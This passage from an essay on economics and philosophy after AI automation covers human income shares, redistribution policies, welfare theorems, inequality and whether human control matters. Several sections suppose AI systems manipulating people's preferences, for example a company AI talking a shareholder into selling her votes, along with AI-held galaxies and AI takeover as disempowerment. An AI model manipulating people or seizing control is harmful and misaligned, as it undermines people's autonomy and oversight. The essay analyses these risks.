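Machines can absorb resources in this model without being conscious. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes one scenario that this could lead to. People copy their minds into computers, and competition pushes the copies to outsource more and more of their thinking to specialist modules, starting with arithmetic, then writing, and finally decisions about their personal lives. Copies that insist on thinking for themselves fall behind. The result may be a rich and technologically advanced society without a single conscious being, in which "there would be nobody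 there to benefit".

Bostrom raised this as a possibility, not a prediction, to weaken the assumption that evolution, left alone, leads somewhere good. He thought a world of conscious machines whose welfare mattered could be worthwhile, so replacing biological people would not itself be the catastrophe. On his view, nobody can say whether a machine's consumption is a gain without knowing whether the machine experiences anything. Someone who cares specifically about human beings can ask an easier question, which is how much of the output people get.

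### How much of the output people get

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* has a simple way to calculate this. Leaving out tax rates, people's total income is

Inc = (1 − ζ_K) × rK + wH + (1 − ζ_AI) × p × AI + T.

The first term is the income from physical capital such as computers and robots, the second is wages, and the third is the income from AI software. T now stands for government payments to people. Each ζ is the fraction of an asset that belongs to someone else. The paper uses it both for foreigners who own part of a country's capital and for AI systems that control their own earnings. For inequality within the country, it calls the two cases "entirely identical".

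Suppose output is 100 before full automation and all of it is people's income. Output then rises to 1,000, of which 5 is wages and 995 is income from capital. If people own 5% of the capital, they receive about 50 from it and 5 in wages, so their income is about 55. Their income has nearly halved even though the economy has grown tenfold. They would need to own about 9.5% of the capital to get back to 100.

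The comparison with foreign owners works less well for judging welfare. When foreigners own a country's factories, the profits still go to people, so an economist counting everyone in the world would see a transfer. When AI systems keep the profits, human income falls worldwide. Whether anyone else gains depends on whether the AI systems are welfare subjects, beings whose own good counts when outcomes are compared.

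Inequality statistics could also improve while people became worse off. In the example, wages would be 0.5% of human income if people owned all the capital, but 9% if they owned 5% of it. People's wages differ much less than their wealth does, so their incomes would become more equal as AI systems came to own more of the capital. The paper notes this effect and the lower total income that would accompany it.

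For policy, the paper's main argument is about which input will be scarce. Software can spread to every machine that is able to run it, so the limit on growth becomes the number of computers and robots. Their share of income approaches 100%, while the shares of human work and AI software approach zero. The paper compares policies by their effect once all essential tasks are automated:

| Policy | Inequality in ownership | Inequality in income |
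|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits to build computers or robots, with the revenue paid out | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on energy or land, paid out | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption, paid out | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on the use of AI software, paid out | Unchanged | Unchanged |

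The software tax (often called a "token tax", after the units of text that AI models process) might reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, because few people own AI software, but later there would be little software income left to tax. The paper favors UBC partly because it gives owners less reason to hide capital or move it abroad, and because payments grow automatically with the capital stock. But ownership would become concentrated again if people could sell or accumulate their holdings.

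A consumption tax could fail if it falls only on people. In the example, if people spent all 55 of their income, a 20% tax on their spending would raise about 11. A 20% tax on capital income would raise 199, including 189 from AI-owned capital, and paying all of it out to people would raise their income from 55 to about 244. UBC has a similar limitation that the paper's measures of inequality do not capture. Dividing up the 5% of capital that people own would make them more equal, but their total income would still be 55 unless the government also acquired some of the AI systems' capital.

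The paper also describes a basic income as neutral for inequality unless the taxes that fund it fall unequally. Whether that is true depends on how inequality is measured. If two people with incomes of 10 and 90 each receive another 100, the gap between them is still 80, but the richer person now has 1.7 times the poorer one's income instead of nine times. These results come from a deliberately simple framework that leaves out how people save, work or respond to taxes, and assumes governments can still collect taxes from whoever owns the machines.

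### Preferences that somebody else can change

Even if people had plenty of money, they might not decide for themselves what to want. Economists usually take preferences as given. They know that advertising works and that people make mistakes, but most models of the whole economy leave these effects out.

One critic of post-AGI economics compares people among much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old living with her parents. The child has preferences, but her parents can usually change them, sometimes by force or trickery but often just by pointing out a consequence or taking her somewhere new. She will probably adopt their religion, and she knows so little about the world that adults could easily exploit her. The law therefore limits how adults may influence children. People might need similar protection from AI systems, which would be hard to reconcile with the liberal assumption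 that adults know what is good for them.

The comparison with children is useful because a child's agreement to a trade doesn't prove the trade was good for her. It is less convincing in other ways. Most parents love their children, and children grow up. Adults can also get help from AI advisers that work for them, if such advisers are trustworthy. Societies already protect adults from addictive drugs and fraud without giving up liberalism, so protecting them from manipulation might not require much more.

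Suppose a woman owns voting shares that she would not sell for less than $1,000. A company's AI system talks to her every day for a month, after which she happily sells them to the company for $200. She and the company have both gained according to her new preferences, but she has lost $800 according to her old ones. An economist who looks only at the sale would record a mutually beneficial trade, because the first welfare theorem provides no way to choose between the two sets of preferences.

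One answer is to count only what people would want if they were well informed. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends such theories against several objections, including that it isn't feasible to work out people's informed preferences. This approach deals well with lies. If the company falsely told the woman that her votes had no legal force, her informed preference would be to keep them. The approach helps less if everything the company said was true and she stopped caring about having a say.

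### Who counts in an efficient market

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, revises the first welfare theorem for economies in which machines can act for themselves. Each person's well-being becomes

W(x, r, s),

where x is the goods they have, r is their rights and freedoms, and s is the state of institutions such as courts and safety rules. Perrier then classifies every AI system before any trading starts:

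| Category | Role | Does its own good count? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Does what its design and users determine | No |
| Delegate | Chooses on behalf of somebody else | No |
| Agent | Directs its own economic activity | Yes |
| Welfare subject | Matters morally, for instance because it is conscious | Yes |

In the sense used so far, the last two are welfare subjects. People always count, even if machines make all their decisions. An AI system does not count merely because it is clever or powerful, and Perrier does not claim that any current system should count.

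Whether an economy counts as efficient can depend on whether AI systems are classified as tools or as welfare subjects. Suppose that AI systems keep 945 of the 1,000 units of output. If they are tools, this is very wasteful, because giving that output to people would make people better off and nobody worse off. If they are welfare subjects, the same transfer would harm them, so the economy could already be Pareto efficient. Perrier requires only that somebody settles the classification, or a procedure for making it, before trade begins. The theorem therefore doesn't protect against a government that classifies AI systems wrongly, or against AI companies that lobby for a favourable classification.

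Delegates create a different problem, because a delegate may not aim for what its owner wants. Suppose a shopping agent chooses between two laptops worth 10 and 7 to its owner. The agent scores them 8 and 9, so it buys the second, and the owner loses 3. Perrier proves that, for well-behaved problems, the loss is never more than twice the agent's largest scoring error. The largest error here is 2, so the loss cannot exceed 4. If the agent hires another agent, the second one's errors combine with its own. The bound is less reassuring for decisions where nobody can say how large the error might be.

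Perrier's theorem is that markets remain efficient if they deal with all these problems. Delegates must choose as their owners would, after accounting for the cost of any difference. Nobody may manipulate another's beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation. Buyers must be able to verify what they buy and who is liable for it. Every right that matters must have a price, or the law must assign or protect it. The usual conditions on prices still apply.

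The proof is then the same as the classical one, with rights added to the list of goods. Perrier agrees with the objection that these are ordinary market failures, but argues that AI would make them much more common. That is a fair defence of the theorem as a checklist for finding what has gone wrong, but the theorem is a weak reason for confidence in markets because its conditions rule out most of what people fear.

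The theorem can show that people are making the best of the rights they have, but not that they have enough rights. Perrier compares only outcomes with the same institutions, and holds fixed any rights that the law assigns or protects instead of leaving them to the market. For example, an economy in which no citizen has the right to overrule an automated company could pass the test, because every alternative in the comparison also denies citizens that right.

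### What redistribution cannot supply

Perrier (2026), in a second paper also titled *Post-AGI Economies*, asks whether governments could still reach any efficient outcome with transfers. One obstacle is what Perrier calls non-fungible rights, which some people would not give up for any quantity of goods. These might include the right to refuse medical treatment or to decide who raises one's children. If a person lacks such a right, no payment can compensate them, so the law has to provide the right itself.

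Timing is another obstacle, because people trade after the government pays a transfer. If an AI system can change what people want in between, the outcome may not be the one the government planned. In the earlier example, a government might give everyone voting shares to spread control, but a company might persuade most people to sell before they vote.

AI systems that count as welfare subjects would make redistribution harder still, since they might copy or rewrite themselves. Suppose that 100 people share 1,000 equally and receive 10 each. If an AI system with an equal claim joined them and made 899 copies of itself, there would be 1,000 claimants and each would get 1. A government would need to decide before the copying started whether copies count as separate beings. Some AI systems might also have different preferences in different contexts, so a government trying to make them better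 off would have to decide which preferences to satisfy.

Perrier lists seven conditions that the usual proof of the second theorem needs, covering these problems and others, such as whether officials can check that people received what the plan intended. A government can settle fairness by moving money and leave everything else to markets only when these conditions hold. This result concerns one method of proof, so it does not show that redistribution fails when a condition does, and Perrier allows that other arrangements might work. But it does undermine the claim that enough money could always give displaced people everything they had before, or better.

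### Whether governments should subsidise jobs

Some people would like governments to preserve jobs even if machines can do them better. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) argues that the choice between a basic income and a job guarantee depends on whether work provides meaning that people cannot get elsewhere, in which case replacing lost pay would not fully compensate them for losing their jobs.

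By Korinek and Juelfs's reasoning, the benefits people get from work besides pay would not justify a subsidy, because people will accept lower pay to get them. Someone who loves gardening for other people may do it for $5 an hour, or for nothing, if they have enough to live on. Such jobs can survive without a subsidy as long as people have other income.

Korinek and Juelfs's model adds the enjoyment of work, x(αℓ), to well-being, where α measures how much a person gets from each hour of work besides pay. If α is greater than v′(1)/x′(0), the first moments of work add more to well-being than the free time they replace, and the person should work some of the time even if they produce nothing. People who dislike their jobs should stop once they can afford to. Jacobs's median worker, who would leave for 80% of salary, is closer to that group. Some people may value their work so much that no payment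 would make up for losing it, and in the model they should never stop.

A subsidy therefore needs some benefit that the worker leaves out of the decision. It could be a benefit to other people, such as livelier neighbourhoods or a more stable democracy. Or the worker could be making a mistake, like a lonely person who turns down a job that would in fact make them happier. In money terms, the right subsidy for another hour of work is

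benefit to others + (true benefit to the worker − benefit the worker expects).

If an hour of a village shopkeeper's work gives other people $3 of benefit, and gives the shopkeeper company worth $4 when they expected only $2, the subsidy should be 3 + (4 − 2) = $5 an hour. The formula can also give a tax, because some work harms other people. Commuters slow one another down, and people who work long hours for status lower the status of everyone else. It can also give a tax when people overestimate how much happiness their work brings them.

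Korinek and Juelfs doubt that governments could apply this well, since people disagree about which effects of work are good. They also expect society could find cheaper ways to provide the good ones. In the long run they prefer an unconditional basic income, and they hope people would come to see the end of work as a retirement humanity had earned. The German evidence does suggest that retirement is easier on people than unemployment. During the transition, Korinek and Juelfs would support jobs for people who want them, because parents have taught their children for generations that hard work is a virtue. They also point out that transfers improve the jobs that remain. People who don't need the money can turn down bad jobs, so employers have to offer higher pay or better conditions.

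### Where the test for subsidies fails

The argument that people will accept lower pay applies only to those who can afford to. A tenant with no savings cannot take a $5 job, however much they love it. This is a reason to give people money before asking what their work is worth to them, which supports a basic income more than it supports subsidies.

Employers also have to want the workers. Someone whose supervision costs a firm more than their work saves, as in the earlier example, would have to pay the firm for the job, which minimum-wage laws forbid almost everywhere. Korinek and Juelfs mention a rule that would require companies to hire a certain number of people for every million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. This would create the jobs and encourage firms to make them pleasant, but a company could comply by paying people to do pleasant work that serves no purpose.

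The most serious problem is that much of what people value in work depends on somebody needing that work. Consider a surgeon who would have worked for free when patients depended on her. Once machines operate better than she can, she would not pay to stand beside one in the operating theatre. An economist who measured how much pay she would give up for the jobs still available would conclude that she didn't care much about work. But she has lost something she cared about a great deal, which the measurement misses because no remaining job offers it. A subsidy that paid for her to be in the room would not bring it back, because the patient still would not need her.

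Standard theory does count the surgeon's loss, because being needed is one of her preferences. In a complete accounting, the hospital would weigh her loss against what patients gain, but neither the hospital nor the company that sells the machine has a reason to do so. Korinek and Juelfs recognize that firms may automate too much when a job has benefits that nobody pays for. With surgery, the patients' gain would probably be far larger than the surgeon's loss. That is harder to say of teachers or local journalists, whose work also connects people with one another.

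Workers also have little reason to consider the bargaining power that their work gives other people. As with voting shares, people who think only of themselves may end up with less of it than would be good for the group. Ordinary job subsidies would add little bargaining power, because machines could replace striking workers the same day. Paying engineers to stay able to run the power grid without AI would help more. They might spend most of their time practising, which would look wasteful in an ordinary year, but their skills would give a country some ability to refuse the machines' terms.

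The part of the formula about mistakes requires somebody to know better than workers what is good for them. Economists who judge outcomes by people's own preferences are usually reluctant to claim such knowledge, and Korinek and Juelfs worry about some members of society imposing their choices on others. Their worry is reasonable as long as people form their own preferences. But if AI companies could persuade workers that they would be happier at home, as they could persuade the shareholder to sell her votes, a worker's willingness to leave for a small payment would no longer show that the job was worth little to them.

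## How large a share of resources people need

People could lose most of their share of the world's wealth and still become much richer. If the economy grew a millionfold and people kept only 1% of it, they would have 10,000 times today's resources. How good that would be depends on what they want resources for.

Economists describe this with a utility function, a formula that turns resources into well-being. In the table, x is people's resources as a multiple of today's, and the last three columns give the fraction of the possible gain people would get under different formulas.

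| Share people keep | Resources (x) | Levels off: 1 − 1/x | Logarithmic: ln x | Linear: x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 83% | 10% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 99.99% | 67% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99% | 33% | 0.01% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the logarithmic formula, every doubling of resources adds the same amount of well-being. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings and a 10,000-fold increase takes about 13, so people who keep 1% get two thirds of the possible gain. Someone with logarithmic utility would therefore be indifferent between a certain 10,000-fold increase and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the full millionfold increase and a one-third chance of staying where they are. Someone with linear utility would take the gamble at any chance of winning above 1%.

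The two-thirds figure depends on growth. If the economy grew only a hundredfold, people with 1% of it would be as well off as they are now, and if it grew a trillionfold they would get 83% of the possible gain. But under the logarithmic formula, having 1% of the economy instead of all of it lowers well-being by as much as losing 99% of today's resources would, however much the economy grows.

### Comfort, contests and large projects

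Beyond some point, more resources add little comfort. In the Forethought essay on whether labour is a luxury, Trammell imagines people who own warehouses of luxury cars, clothes and fresh food, and who would gain almost nothing from having twice as much. The benefits of most medical care level off too, because a healthy person gains nothing from being cured again.

The value of extra years of life might not level off. Trammell lists years of life among the goods that some people would never have enough of. Someone who valued every extra year equally would lose a lot by having 1% of the economy instead of all of it, but with 1% they could still pay for far more years than anyone can now.

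With contest goods, people can end up worse off than they are today, because the benefit depends on how much they have compared with others. Trammell's examples include weapons, cybersecurity, legal services, marketing, political evangelism and beauty products. An army with 10,000 times as many drones as today would be in a weaker position if a rival that is now its equal had a million times as many as it has now.

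A small share of resources protects people better in some contests than in others. Trammell suggests that once both sides in a lawsuit have spent enough, the evidence mostly decides the case and extra lawyers hardly change the odds. A party with 1% of a vast economy could then afford all the legal help that makes a difference. In war, by contrast, very large forces might outweigh the luck that sometimes saves an underdog, so that the bigger spender almost always wins. People with 1% could therefore be fairly safe while courts settle disputes, but in great danger if courts stopped doing so.

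People also have to compete for scarce land if others want it. Suppose people earn 10,000 times as much as before but only 1% of all income, and AI systems earn the rest. If both spend a hundredth of their income on natural beaches, beaches cost a million times as much as before, and people can afford only 1% of the coast. If the AI systems spend nothing on beaches, people can keep the whole coast for the same hundredth of their income.

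Growth does least for people who want status, because nobody moves up the wealth rankings when everyone's fortune doubles. Trammell expects the rich to compete at first for things in short supply, but they can also gain status by owning more of something productive, such as a rocket company, or by ranking higher among the richest people.

Large altruistic projects can absorb any amount of money. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, argues that even people with weak altruistic preferences would spend most of their money on them if they became rich enough. Take someone whose well-being is

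ln c + g/1,000,000,

where c is the dollars she spends on herself and g the dollars she gives to a cause. An extra dollar on herself is worth 1/c, so she spends the first million on herself and gives away the rest. With $100,000 she gives nothing, and with $100 million she gives 99%.

Today's billionaires don't behave like this. The essay estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at 5%, and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Selfish wants can also be insatiable, for instance if someone collects galaxies or wants ever more shrines to themselves. In either case, the insatiable wants would come to dominate a rich person's spending. The share of resources people own could therefore matter more to them as they get richer, even though their comfort no longer depends on it.

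### Dividing resources between different aims

A very unequal division can satisfy two parties who want different things. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers conscious AI systems that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people do. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would then give everything to the digital minds, even if humanity perished.

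Shulman and Bostrom propose giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to people. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view it may be more than 90% as good as people keeping everything, because the economy would be so large.

People with 0.01% of resources could easily get 90% of the possible gain if well-being levels off. Under the first formula in the table, they would get it once the economy had grown 100,000-fold. Under the logarithmic formula, the economy would have to grow by a factor of 10^40. Forethought's *Better Futures* puts the number of galaxies that people could ever affect at 20 billion. If each were as bright as the Milky Way, their combined light would supply only about 10^34 times the energy that humanity uses now. By that rough measure, people could get about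 88% of the possible gain under the logarithmic formula, but only if people and digital minds used almost everything within reach.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar bargain between groups of people. Those with common-sense values get the Milky Way, and total utilitarians get all the other galaxies. The utilitarians give up almost nothing, because in their view even an ideal society across the whole Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of the value of the best future.

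Such bargains work badly when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. If one group wants every star to power the worship of one god and another wants every star for a different god, they can only split the stars. But people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might both be satisfied by creating beings with plenty of each.

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. Forethought warns that if bad outcomes weigh much more than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value.

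How people use their share matters too. *Better Futures* argues that the best uses of resources are probably far better than typical ones. If the best use were 1,000 times as good as a typical one, putting 1% of resources to the best use would do ten times as much good as putting all of them to a typical use. A linear altruist might therefore prefer a small share that people control carefully to a large share that nobody controls.

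The first division of new resources could last a very long time. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* points out that if whoever reached other star systems first could claim them, a tiny number of people might end up with nearly all of them. Dividing the systems equally and limiting trade would avoid that, but would give many of them to people who had no use for them.

Shulman and Bostrom think that describing a good division is easier than keeping to it. Copying digital minds could dilute any shared income and let those minds outvote people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying, which they compare to the rules societies would probably adopt if anyone could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They also suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, though they acknowledge that designing minds to consent is ethically questionable.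 People with 0.01% of resources could hardly enforce the division themselves.

### Who would hold the human share

Averages across humanity don't show how people divide their share among themselves. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that under full automation, inequality would keep growing unless governments acted. Their title refers to a 2013 book in which the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because rich people save more and earn higher returns.

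Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. They compare capital with water in a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs a new oasis earns more, but if all the owners keep digging until the desert becomes a swamp, water is almost free and its users get most of the benefit. They argue that machines have worked in much the same way, since a second oven is worth little without a second baker. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, which supports this account, at least for the United States.

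Machines that need no workers would stay useful however many were built, so nearly all income would go to their owners. Trammell and Patel show how unequal incomes could become using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

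But people own different assets. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house doesn't help make chips or robots. Shares in public companies would gain more, but the richest 1% of households own 54% of the shares held by households, while the bottom half own 1%. That makes the Gini coefficient for shares about 0.9, and private companies have even fewer owners. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might reach 0.95, though they offer this as an illustration and do not derive it. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

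The Gini coefficient would be 0.95 if the richest 1% received 96% of all income and everyone else shared the other 4% equally. Each person outside the top 1% would then get about 4% of the average income. That would be about 40,000 times today's average in an economy that had grown a millionfold, but only about 40% of today's average in one that had grown tenfold.

Even this example overstates how well the poorest would do. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so they would gain nothing from growth in the value of capital. They would live on transfers or wages, and in Restrepo's model wages stop growing while output keeps rising.

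Inequality would stop at 0.95 only if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. Suppose two families start with equal capital and earn 20% a year, but the first reinvests nine tenths of its income and the second reinvests half. After 50 years, the first family is about 33 times as rich as the second, although the second is 117 times as rich as when it started. Today, the children of a family that has spent its capital can earn wages and build up savings of their own, but under full automation they would have almost no way to do so.

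The rich would probably earn higher returns as well, because many of the fastest-growing companies are private and open mainly to large investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. AI might help small savers pool their money or value private companies, but Trammell and Patel expect some of the gap in returns to remain.

Income differences between countries could also become permanent. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, by importing machines and methods that made their underused workers more productive. If production no longer needed workers, each country's income would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Countries with plenty of oil or minerals might do better, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

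### Whether owners would get everything

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the capital share but doubts that it would get close to 100%. For that to happen, capital would have to keep accumulating forever, but people invest only while the return covers their machines' loss in value and rewards them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, a new machine must earn at least 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with the capital share at 70% or 80%.

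Much of that 30% is obsolescence, which slows accumulation less than it seems to. A machine becomes obsolete because better ones are available for the same money, so a saver who loses on the old machine gets more for the next dollar. Shortages of land or energy, which Albrecht also mentions, seem more likely to stop accumulation. Until they did, machines that built more machines could keep earning high returns.

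Inequality would still be extreme if the capital share stopped at 80%. If the Gini coefficient for capital income were 0.95 and everyone earned the same wage, the coefficient for total income would be 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, higher than South Africa's. But workers would be much better off than in Trammell and Patel's scenario, because they would share a fifth of a far larger economy.

### A global tax on capital

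Trammell and Patel propose taxing capital at rates that rise steeply with wealth. They think this could be easier to justify than high taxes are today, because governments would no longer need to reward people for working hard or starting companies. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidize small ones. People tend to care less about their heirs' money than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Taxing inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than other capital taxes would.

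The tax would have to be global because owners can move their investments more easily than people can move house. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, so the investor spends all the income from both on new machines in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of it as the high-tax country after about eight years. At 100% a year, it takes less than a year. Countries can put pressure on tax havens today. In 2010 a US law threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States if they did not report American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. But in a fully automated economy, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined, and other countries could then put little pressure on it.

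A high tax could also leave the poor with less in the long run. Trammell and Patel admit that it would slow growth more than capital taxes do now, because growth would come from saving. If the tax gave everyone the same income but cut growth from 20% to 15% a year, someone who would otherwise get 4% of the average income would be much better off at first. But after about 75 years, they would have been richer without the tax if their share had stayed at 4%. If their share had kept shrinking, they would be better off with the tax for longer. A small tax would avoid most of this tradeoff. Once the economy had grown a millionfold, paying out 1% of income equally would give everyone 10,000 times today's average income.

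Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers want 4% a year after tax, a 50% tax means capital has to earn 8% before tax. Capital earns more only when there is less of it, and less capital means lower wages. A global tax would not solve this, because people could still avoid it by spending instead of saving. The objection is serious while labour earns much of the income, but it matters less once wages are a tiny part of the economy. It also leaves out what the government does with the revenue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that transfers can obviously raise what workers consume.

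Other taxes would do less economic harm but would not achieve everything Trammell and Patel want. A tax on natural resources would not slow growth or drive anything abroad, but it could raise at most about 5% of income. That would be plenty to keep everyone comfortable in an economy that had grown a millionfold, but too little to limit inequality.

In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that, in a simple economy where only capital produces anything, a flat tax on consumption paid out equally would not distort anyone's choices. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tom Holden prefers a consumption tax because he thinks only inequality in consumption matters. But such a tax would still let ownership concentrate, and Trammell and Patel want the power that comes with capital to stay widely spread. They think spreading this power is the main reason to keep private property,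 since otherwise the state might as well own all the capital and share out the income.

Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, so that the wealth of determined savers could not outgrow everyone else's. Mowshowitz objects that this would reward enormous waste. He also doubts that inheritance taxes would raise much if people stopped dying of old age, or that anyone could collect a tax from the owner of a distant galaxy.

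### Whether inequality matters when everyone is rich

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks why it should matter who owns the robots if they meet every material need. He accepts that people judge their lives by comparison and thinks social media has made this worse by showing everyone how the rich live. But he argues that if people still envy each other amid abundance, they should also still want human company and human-made things. He thinks courtship alone could support a whole economy, because nobody would impress a partner with mass-produced gifts from a robot.

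This could make workers rich without making them equal to owners. If 1% of the income in an economy a million times the size of today's paid for human work, total wages would be 10,000 times today's total income. Workers could buy huge amounts of machine-made goods, but on average an hour's pay would still buy about an hour of someone else's time. Trammell doubts that the desire for status would keep money flowing to workers, because wealth would gradually concentrate among people who compete by investing and have little reason to spend it on human work.

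Scott Alexander is more optimistic in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He writes that even if a few oligarchs took over, "you'll be fine". He reasons that because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

Suppose the economy grew a millionfold, and the richest 1% received 96% of income and gave away 6% of their share, the rate at which billionaires give now. If the money reached everyone equally, each person would get about 58,000 times today's average income. If the economy grew only twentyfold, they would get slightly more than today's average. But donors could stop giving whenever they liked, and today's donations do not reach everyone equally.

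Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* lists reasons why the gap between rich and poor might not last or matter. Voters might tax fortunes until they grew more slowly than the economy, and rich people with very many children would divide their wealth among them. With only about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, most people might never meet anyone much richer than themselves. Alexander adds that large gaps could also appear between friends. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would soon have $25 million, while a friend who spent it all would have only the next payment.

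Mowshowitz thinks the division of wealth between people is the wrong thing to worry about. He agrees that inequality would grow without limit if people kept owning the capital, could invest sensibly among minds far more capable than theirs, and had property rights that lasted indefinitely at any scale. But he sees no reason to expect any of these conditions to hold, and he thinks AI systems able to own property would end up with nearly all of it. This is a good objection to Trammell and Patel's essay as a forecast, but they say they only want to work out what follows if Piketty's model holds and AI brings about growth driven by capital.

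Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times what he has now and freedom from ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. The objection he takes most seriously is that great wealth becomes political power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires only wanted to improve their gadgets and now admits that some of them sway elections or buy news media.

People who want only comfort still have a reason to care about their share of resources, because their income depends on laws and influence over laws is a contest good. How large a share they need depends on how much money can buy in politics. If campaign spending stops changing votes beyond some point, as Trammell suggests legal spending stops changing verdicts, people with 1% of wealth and most of the votes could protect themselves. If the side that spends the most nearly always wins, even 40% of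 wealth might not be enough.

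## Whether human control is valuable in itself

Suppose that machines make all the important decisions about the economy and the law, but everyone is rich and safe and will stay that way however little influence they have. Satisfaction surveys could not show whether these people had lost anything, because they might all be satisfied even if they had. Philosophers rely on definitions and imagined cases instead.

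### What disempowerment means

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over people, the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things, the ability to pursue a wide range of aims. One person can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer can do more, and so can the patients.

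Power over people need not disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where. The coach doesn't disempower the players, because they agree to this and it is good for their careers. Power over people disempowers them when it is illegitimate, for instance because the powerful can ignore the interests of those people.

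Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination means that somebody has illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and a sense of meaning. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the course of civilization.

In one of Bales's examples, AI systems fill the Milky Way with a civilization of their own and leave Earth to people, perhaps because people have weapons that deter an attack. People on Earth govern themselves and live well, but they have no say over the rest of the galaxy, where nearly everything happens. Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment, because he thinks the answer depends partly on whether the outcome would be bad.

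Individuals and nations can also lose control when humanity does not:

| Situation | An ordinary person | A nation | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A democracy today | Runs their own life and has a tiny say in public affairs | Governs itself | People make all the decisions, though nobody directs the whole |
| One human dictator rules the world through loyal machines | Has no say in public affairs | Has lost control | Still in control, through one person |
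| AI systems govern one country | Has no say in public affairs | Has lost control | Still in control elsewhere |
| AI systems hold the galaxy and people keep Earth | As today | As today | Has lost most of its influence |

Writers often move between people's control over their own lives and humanity's control over resources without saying so. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) defines autonomy as a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life without external control, and argues that losing it would be an existential risk because it would make people more like slaves. But people who kept Earth while machines ran the rest of the galaxy would not be like slaves. Even someone with no say in the economy might still choose whom to marry, what to believe and how to spend the day. Anyone who argues from autonomy therefore has to explain why running one's own life requires a share in running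 everything else.

### Living by somebody else's permission

One answer is that people cannot really run their own lives if somebody else could stop them at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of this idea, which goes back to the Roman republic. Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. People are free in a choice only if nobody else can interfere in it at will.
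2. Lacking this freedom is bad for them, even if nobody ever interferes.
3. Machines that ran everything could interfere at will in people's most important choices.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit explains the first premise with a row of open doors. He argues that someone who can walk through any of them is still not free if a doorkeeper could shut any door on a whim, because they get through only with the doorkeeper's permission. Roman republicans said the same of a slave with a kindly master, who lives by the master's permission even if the master never gives an order. Pettit calls this domination, and freedom from it non-domination.

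Pettit, following Isaiah Berlin, holds that a contented slave is still not free. Berlin objected to the view that people are free whenever they can do what they want, because it implies that prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. So even if everyone in a fully automated society said they were happy with the arrangement, that would not show they were free.

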